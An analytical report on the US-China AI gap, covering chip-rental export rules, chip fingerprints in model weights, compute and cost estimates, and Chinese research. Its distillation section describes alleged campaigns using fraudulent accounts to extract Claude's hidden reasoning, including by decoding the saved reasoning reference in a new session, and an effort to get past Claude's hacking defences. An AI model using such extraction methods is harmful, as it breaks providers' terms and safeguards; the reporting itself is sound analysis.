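Until late 2026, renting chips abroad was generally legal for Chinese companies. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts it. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops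 and social networks.

CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

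A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of American laboratories, but at V3's utilisation it could have trained V3 in about five months. The rule therefore limits how quickly a Chinese laboratory can train a model of that size on rented chips, and puts much larger models out of reach unless it gets a licence or splits the work between unconnected sites. Estimates of Chinese computing power made before the rule may now be too high, and Reuters has linked tighter rental conditions to delays at Zhipu AI.

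### Traces of chips in published models

An open-weight model can contain evidence of which chips its developer used. Before training, the developer fills the model with random numbers, and traces of them survive training. The arrangement of these numbers depends on the number of processor cores in the chip that generates them. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

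*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), by the non-profit research group Unemployment Labs, looked for these traces and found a Blackwell pattern in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies had the Hopper pattern. The group also tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

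This is good evidence that the companies had access to Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that they trained the models on them, because a developer could set the starting numbers on one chip and train on others. It also does not show where the chips were. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the 152-core pattern, which fits the GB300, but the smuggled and the rented chips would have produced the same pattern.

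Unemployment Labs also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that Unemployment Labs is not confident in those numbers because they rest on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the weights.

### Why two estimates of 2.8 million are weaker than they look

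ChinaTalk's demand-side article reached the same total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents by a separate route, and its author did not see the supply-side count until both were finished. It estimates how much computing Chinese chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems and laboratories use, and works back to the number of chips:

- Running finished models keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Since installed chips are busy about 55% of the time, this takes 431,000.
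- Training takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
- Only 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The total depends heavily on the 20% figure, which is largely a guess. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are installed but idle, yet the article divides it by 20%, the share of all chips in use. About 271,000 chips are busy at an average moment, including those used for training. Dividing that number by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of the published total. The agreement between the two articles is therefore little reason to trust either more.

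### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known number in the debate about Chinese AI is the cost of DeepSeek V3, $5.576 million. DeepSeek's technical report calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800 chip.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
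| Extending the model to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

The total is the notional cost of renting chips for one successful training run. The report said that this figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the purchase of chips.

In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending at about $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to operate them. It believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds, shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The estimate rests on industry information that outsiders cannot check, and the fund used some of the chips for trading. It is compatible with the $5.6 million figure, which covers only a training run that used 2,048 chips for 57 days.

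The paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, published in *Nature* after peer review in September 2025, led to the same confusion again. It put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, so that figure covers only the additional training. Training both models cost about $5.9 million by this method.

Many people took the $5.6 million to be the full cost of building a frontier model, rather than the cost of a single training run, and drew conclusions that do not follow from it. Some concluded that China had found a way to do without large numbers of chips, a belief that contributed to the fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025. Others recognised that nobody could build a frontier laboratory for $5.6 million, and concluded that DeepSeek was lying. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that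 DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about.

The reported chip-hours are plausible. A model of V3's size, trained on the amount of text that DeepSeek reports, would need about that many at ordinary utilisation. DeepSeek may still have had undisclosed chips, but the $5.6 million figure is not evidence that it did.

DeepSeek's efficiency was also real, though less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 2.7 × 10^25 operations, about eight times as many as V3. Comparing the cost of DeepSeek's single run with an American company's yearly budget gives a ratio in the hundreds or thousands, mostly because the two figures count different things.

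The opposite mistake, counting the full price of a computing cluster as the cost of one model, can inflate estimates. Unemployment Labs values some of the Blackwell clusters behind the newest Chinese models at $200 million to $300 million, using a purchase price of about $70,000 per chip. If a laboratory trains a model for two and a half months on a $250 million cluster that lasts four years, the training run accounts for about $13 million of the purchase price. The $250 million and $13 million figures are both correct, and a newspaper could report either as the model's cost.

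### Unreleased models

Almost every lag in months compares release dates, but a laboratory has a model before it releases it. If both countries' laboratories waited equally long, the delays would cancel. Otherwise,

real lag = published lag + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind GPT-5.3 Codex by release date. Suppose OpenAI had used GPT-5.3 Codex internally for six weeks, and Moonshot had used Kimi K3 for two. The real lag would then be about 6.2 months.

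The six-week figure comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's employees had for six weeks before its launch in April. scaling01 notes that their version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. During those weeks, anyone comparing released models was measuring China against a frontier that Anthropic had already passed.

Mythos Preview lengthens the forward-looking lag, because Chinese laboratories have further to go, but it does not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 is not close to its level. An unreleased American model can therefore increase the real distance to the frontier without changing the published lag.

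American laboratories probably wait longer than Chinese ones to release a finished model. scaling01 thinks the Americans' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the real gap, and suspects OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back their strongest models in July because they were unsure of the legal position. scaling01 gives no measurement for either claim. How long Chinese laboratories wait is even less certain, because they rarely say when they finished a model.

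Some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models closed. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Evaluators can still test such a model, so it does not distort direct comparisons of the two countries. But comparisons between open and closed models leave it out, and so make China look further behind than it is. Closed models are also harder to study indirectly, because outsiders cannot count their parameters or search their weights for traces of Blackwell chips.

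| What the estimate misses | Effect on the published lag |
|---|---|
| American laboratories hold models back | Too short |
| Chinese laboratories hold models back | Too long |
| The best Chinese model is closed, and the estimate compares open models with closed ones | Too long |
| A secret Chinese state model is better than any public one | Too long |

Very little is known about state and military models. ChinaTalk's demand-side article says that military use of AI leaves essentially no public trace. It assumes that five state or military-linked organisations train models, and that running surveillance, military-related and industrial systems takes 45,000 H100-equivalents. The article gives the 45,000 figure with less confidence than any of its other numbers.

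Chip counts are too imprecise to rule out a secret model. If Unemployment Labs is roughly right about the scale of recent training runs, 4,000 Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to train a model like Kimi K3. That is 0.4% of ChinaTalk's total, and the margin of error on the total is more than a hundred times that amount. This shows only that the Chinese state could have obtained enough chips. There is no public evidence that it has trained a model better than the ones Chinese companies sell.

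## Evidence of imitation: training on American models' outputs

Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than their American rivals, yet their best models are only months behind. One possible explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

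### How distillation works

A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on what comes back. In the textbook form, the developer uses the teacher's output probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the student gives to it. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. L is then 1.29. It falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

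This form needs access to the teacher's internal probabilities. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American AI developers, explains that outsiders who distil a closed model without permission often see only its text. For each token, the formula then reduces to −log q, where q is the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over enough answers, this still pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities, but it takes more answers because each one shows only the tokens the teacher wrote instead of the whole distribution.

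The most useful text for training a student model is often the teacher model's reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer. Training on the answers to hard problems alone does little to help the student solve other problems, because the answers don't show how to reach them. Companies usually hide the full reasoning from users for this reason, and much of the dispute is about attempts to extract it.

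A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the stronger model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the student is trained on its own answers rather than the stronger model's, it could in principle become better than its grader at some tasks.

All of these methods are ordinary practice when a developer has permission. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that major companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. DeepSeek similarly trained V4 to imitate its own specialist models. Academics often distil commercial models for research too.

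Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese lab that trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission therefore breaks Anthropic's terms, whichever method it uses. Anthropic also alleges that accounts were opened with stolen credit cards, which would be wrong even if its terms allowed distillation.

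### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September it accused seven laboratories (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The counts below show the number of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and Claude's reply. Z.ai's September count comes from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

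| Laboratory | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Xiaomi and SenseTime are the other two laboratories in the September account. Reuters put the total at nearly 200 million exchanges, and the four September counts in the table add up to about 190 million.

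Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in February from internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

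The September account describes how the laboratories obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more elaborate method, which relied on the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning so that it can continue from it later in the conversation. The two companies saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the original text.

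Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek selected some users of coding programs such as Claude Code and sent their requests to Claude Opus.

If this is true, it is a problem for anyone who measures Chinese models through the developers' own services. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek's hosted model with one of those coding programs could have been measuring Claude for part of the test. Anthropic's examples involve ordinary customers, and there is no sign that forwarding affected a published score. CAISI avoided the risk in its evaluation of V4 Pro by running the weights on chips it had rented. Early tests of Kimi K3 had less protection because Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

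OpenAI made its own accusation on 12 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. This attribution is weaker than Anthropic's because people associated with a company may not be acting for it.

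On 23 April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, principally in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberInsider, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on 8 September, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

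### Denials, interests and what outsiders can check

The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Chinese government has also accused Washington of pursuing AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies do similar things, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Military Times. But at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

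Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. This is compatible with part of Anthropic's account, because Moonshot could have done original work on the architecture and still have trained on Claude's answers. A new architecture helps in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, while distilled reasoning is mostly useful in post-training, the shorter stage that teaches the model to carry out tasks. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about its campaign, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

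Anthropic gains from the claim because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and supports export controls on chips. In February it complained that people were wrongly taking Chinese progress as evidence that the controls don't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. The US government has defended the same controls. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the White House memorandum came out a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. Moonshot has an equally obvious reason to deny the charge, since its customers and investors are paying for its ability to build models.

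Anthropic's motives are more reason to doubt its claims about the effect of distillation than its claims that the campaigns took place. The February and September accounts give specific details that the accused companies could dispute, and they also show that Anthropic failed for months to keep banned users out.

Outsiders can't check the number of exchanges, because the records belong to Anthropic. In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. The September figure, for May to July, is at least 122 million higher. Traffic in July alone can't explain the increase, because 122 million exchanges would take more than 40 days even at the peak rate of just under three million a day. Either the earlier count stopped well before the end of June, or Anthropic later traced more of the old traffic to Alibaba, in which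 case any early count could be a large underestimate.

The agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on its data. The agencies' figures, "millions of requests" and "billions of tokens" since late 2024, are also vaguer and apparently much lower than Anthropic's.

The best evidence outsiders can check comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models.

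An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found the same practice among military researchers. One People's Liberation Army unit needed a model that could handle classified software code without sending it abroad, so its researchers trained a Chinese model on code summaries written by GPT-3.5. The army could run this model on its own networks. These documents show that the practice is common and often done openly. But they mostly concern small, specialised models, and don't show how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

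Outsiders can also test whether a published model writes like Claude. A resemblance is weak evidence that the developer prompted Claude for training data, because the internet now contains a lot of text by American models, and a model trained on that text can pick up their habits.

### How much capability distillation explains

The exchanges appear to contain little text compared with the data used in a whole training run. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Exchanges in which Claude writes software over many steps could be much longer. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 10% of V3's training text.

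Developers are most likely to use this text in post-training, so that is the more relevant comparison. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, enough to process about 28 billion tokens at the speed of its main training run. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would contain five times as many tokens. V3 dates from 2024, and laboratories have probably expanded post-training since, but the alleged quantities are large enough to matter.

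| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges in the February account, at 1,000 tokens each | 0.15 billion |
| V3's post-training, at the speed of its main run | About 28 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges in the September account, at 1,000 tokens each | 151 billion |
| V3's main training run | 14,800 billion |

The exchange counts may include material that never became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so it may not have kept them all. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new architectures, which could speed up its work without any distillation.

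DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, so the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July can't have contributed to the version that CAISI placed eight months behind. By April, Anthropic had announced only 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges, though DeepSeek may have had other sources, including exchanges that Anthropic missed and OpenAI's models. The August version of V4 Pro, which scores six points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, came out after the July exchanges, so distillation is a possible cause of the improvement. But DeepSeek had also had four months to do its own work.

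Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained about five months of frontier progress from later training in 2025. Distillation might account for anything from very little to most of a gain like that.

There is hardly any direct measurement of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it doesn't give the size of the uplift alongside that claim. To measure this, a researcher would train two copies of the same model, one on the teacher's answers and one on the best data the laboratory could have produced without them. Outsiders rarely have this comparison. Comparing the distilled model with a copy that had no post-training would exaggerate the benefit, because no laboratory would skip post-training.

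Published projects show that researchers consider even small collections of another model's answers worth making. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a large Qwen model. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of their effect, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

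Tom's Hardware forecast that the gap could grow to nine months without distillation. If the lag is now four to six months, this implies that distillation shortens the gap by roughly three to five months. That estimate is plausible given the Qwen example, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Whether distilled models fail on new tasks

A model trained on another model's answers to common kinds of question could do well on those and badly on unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results on CAISI's tests fit this pattern.

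OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, however, had almost the same profile. If OpenAI made it by distilling a larger model, as major companies routinely do, the resemblance would support the idea that distillation produces such a profile. But both models may be weaker than the frontier ones for other reasons, such as less training compute, and that weakness may show up first on the hardest tasks. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

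Anthropic's research also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the teacher model's answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If that is right, distillation is more than narrow copying and should improve results on unfamiliar tasks too, so a poor score on a held-out test is not a sign that a model is distilled. People who say that Chinese models are shallow copies, and also that distillation spreads dangerous abilities widely, need to explain how both can be true of the same model.

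Kimi K3 offers a slightly better test, because Anthropic listed the abilities Moonshot had targeted: using tools and doing multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and understanding images. These closely match the tests Moonshot chose to publish for Kimi K3. Anthropic's list includes coding, the model's strongest area, but not the very hard mathematics on which the model did worse. One would expect this pattern if distillation had worked, but also if Moonshot had decided to specialise in software agents, then collected data and ran its own research in the same areas.

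Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fits the copying explanation less well. According to Anthropic, Z.ai targeted Claude's hacking abilities. Infobae reports that the company first tried Claude Fable, found the defences too hard to get past, and moved to Opus 4.6. Weeks later, GLM-5.3 showed a large improvement in hacking. But on Anthropic's harder internal test, GLM-5.3 completed a few tasks and Opus 4.6 completed none. GLM-5.3 therefore seems at least as good at hacking as one of the models it allegedly learned from, though the result could be partly luck, and Z.ai also collected reasoning from the newer Opus 4.8.

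### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's forecast

In late 2026 American companies made distillation harder, which should have shown how much Chinese laboratories depended on it. On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). It also reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could then come out around the middle of 2027.

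One anonymous source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for Z.ai's delay so far, and that the new American rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's account of the Reuters report instead attributed Z.ai's delay to a lack of advanced chips.

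The rule took effect on 19 November, a week before the report, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had until 17 February 2027 to get permission. It is therefore unlikely to have caused much of Z.ai's existing delay. A general shortage of chips or the size of the model could have caused it. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a developer can easily miss a deadline when making a model that much larger. A developer might also blame American safeguards because that is less embarrassing than admitting that a training run went wrong.

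Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. He expects limits on computing power to have a major effect on the flagships' pretraining.

On that reasoning, the first results are evidence against distillation. Moonshot released a smaller update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, and Z.ai released its own, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while the flagship was late. But the laboratories may have built these updates with answers they collected before the defences improved, so a shortage of new material might not show for months. A release date also doesn't measure quality, and the updates might have been better with more distilled data.

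A comparison between companies points the other way. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its chips. If computing power abroad were the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should have been delayed first. By late November, only Z.ai had had a delay, and Moonshot's was still a projection. This evidence is thin too, because it rests on one late model at one company.

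The causes also overlap. Anthropic argued in February that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so a laboratory that loses computing power can make less use of the outputs it has collected. And the defences don't cover every model a laboratory could distil. Reuters' source said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If those models are nearly as good, the tighter defences make distillation somewhat slower and more difficult for Moonshot but don't prevent it.

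Analysts should learn more in the months after February 2027. If Z.ai and DeepSeek keep releasing updates on schedule but their models improve more slowly, distillation was probably important. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind while the others don't, computing power is the better explanation.

### What dependence would mean for the lag

The backward-looking lag doesn't depend on how a Chinese laboratory built its model. A model that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous if it learned the skill from Claude's outputs. Distillation would make the measured lag misleading only if it raised test scores without raising ability on real tasks, and the evidence that it does this is mixed.

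The forward-looking lag is more sensitive to distillation than the backward-looking lag, because it depends on how quickly Chinese models improve from now on. If a third of a follower's yearly gain comes from distillation, and the follower loses access to the leader's outputs and finds no replacement, it will need one and a half times as long to reach the leader's current level. Its backward-looking lag on the day it loses access is unchanged.

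The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies that make the stronger models. If American progress slowed, a laboratory that relied on copying would slow down too, because it would have fewer new abilities to copy. A laboratory that used distillation mainly to save money could continue at greater expense.

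American companies can lengthen the forward-looking lag by keeping their best models from the public, because others can't collect outputs from a model they can't access. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Yet within about four months of Mythos Preview's launch, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have learned from other American models that were nearly as capable, but it apparently didn't need access to Mythos Preview.

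## Evidence of original research in Chinese laboratories

A laboratory can train on a rival model's outputs, which is called distillation, and still do original research, so evidence of distillation doesn't show that Chinese laboratories only copy. People also disagree about what counts as original. Making chatbots cheaper to run takes invention, but it is a different achievement from building the first chatbot.

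| Level of originality | What the laboratory does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a product | Builds a service that works like an existing one | A chatbot modelled on ChatGPT |
| Reproducing a published method | Follows someone else's paper | DeepSeek V3's prediction of several tokens at once, an idea from Meta researchers |
| Improving efficiency | Gets the same ability from less computing power or memory | DeepSeek's sparse attention |
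| Inventing a method that others adopt | Publishes a technique that spreads to other laboratories | GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method |
| Opening a new line of capability | Shows for the first time that AI can do a new kind of task | OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model |

The levels overlap, because a method that saves memory can also spread to other laboratories. A critic who calls Chinese laboratories imitators and a defender who disagrees can both be right if the critic means that none has introduced a new kind of capability and the defender means that other laboratories have adopted their methods.

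DeepSeek's R1 is hard to classify as original or derivative because DeepSeek pursued OpenAI's goal without knowing how OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but did not publish how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method.

### DeepSeek's latent attention

Attention is the step in which a language model draws on the text it has already processed. For each token, the model stores a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. This store grows with every token, and a long document can fill a chip's memory.

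Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, stores one short vector for each token instead:

c = W h

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W is a matrix learned in training. The vector c is much shorter than the keys and values it replaces. Other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values from c when the model uses them.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the size of V3's key-value cache at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document would therefore take up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama.

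Latent attention accounts for only part of that sevenfold difference. Each layer of a model has its own store, and V3 has 61 layers while Llama has 126. Per layer, V3 stores about 1.2 kilobytes and Llama about 4.1. Latent attention therefore reduces storage by a factor of about 3.6, and the rest of the difference comes from V3 having fewer layers.

The idea built on earlier American work. A model runs many attention calculations in parallel, and Google researchers had already saved memory by letting those calculations share keys and values. Llama uses a version of this. Zhao and colleagues, who include DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, credit such methods with "significant inspiration".

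*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) ranks latent attention above standard attention in performance. The company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims only comparable performance. The safer conclusion is that latent attention saves memory with little or no loss of ability.

Other laboratories have adopted it. The French company Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3, and Moonshot used it in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. It appeared in 23% of the new models listed in one quarter of 2026 by hfviewer, an online catalogue of model designs. That count has no named author and comes from a single catalogue, so it is only a rough sign of popularity.

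### Reinforcement learning without a critic

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, the trainer scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The trainer needs a baseline, because a score of 60% is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, gets the baseline from a second model, the critic, which learns to predict the score. Training a critic takes extra memory and computing power.

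Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and the average score of the group is the baseline. The value of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where Rᵢ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the right answers. If all eight are right, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

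Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a small model of 7 billion parameters. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show that GRPO produces better models than PPO. GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources.

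GRPO has spread further than any other Chinese method discussed here. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries for this kind of training, including TRL from the American company Hugging Face, now use a version of its formula. Meta used GRPO to train SWE-RL, a system for fixing software bugs. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, reports that SWE-RL scored 41.0% on a version of the SWE-bench test, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

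### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes each stored token smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the total work.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reduced the computation that attention needs on long texts by adding a small component called an indexer. The indexer scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and the main attention step then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Near the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 60. Doubling the length of the text now only doubles the main step's computation. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation than one in the main step.

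The evidence that this does no harm is unusually well controlled, because DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and made no other change to the design. It trained the indexer to imitate the old model's attention, then trained the whole model on a further 944 billion tokens. The new model performed about as well as the old one on standard tests. It scored four points higher on Artificial Analysis's long-document test, and its Arena rating was nearly the same.

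*DeepSeek-V4* describes a further step in which the model merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens before it selects among them. DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its memory for stored text. A reduction in computation doesn't always produce an equal gain in speed.

Researchers had already tried having models read only part of a text, for example by discarding everything outside a sliding window of recent tokens. DeepSeek contributed a learned method of selection that works in a large commercial model. Moonshot, for example, adopted it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, replacing K3's 24 latent attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse ones (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

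Those layers also contain gates, small learned filters on the output of attention. Alibaba had used gates in Qwen3-Next, after tests in which the gates cut the share of attention wasted on the first token of a text from 47% to under 5%, according to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026). Moonshot therefore combined ideas from two Chinese competitors in one model. Such borrowing doesn't depend on American laboratories, and it helps explain why several Chinese developers improve at about the same time.

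### Moonshot's optimiser and the design of Kimi K3

Moonshot's best-known work on training is on the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text, and is closer to engineering than invention. Most laboratories used an optimiser called AdamW. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues published an alternative, Muon, which evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it.

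In early 2025, Moonshot adapted the Muon optimiser to large-scale training and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model. The company reported that Muon needed about half as much computing power as AdamW to reach the same result. *Dion* (2025), which presents a rival optimiser, credits Moonshot with adapting Muon to large-scale training but warns that Muon could waste a lot of computation in much larger models.

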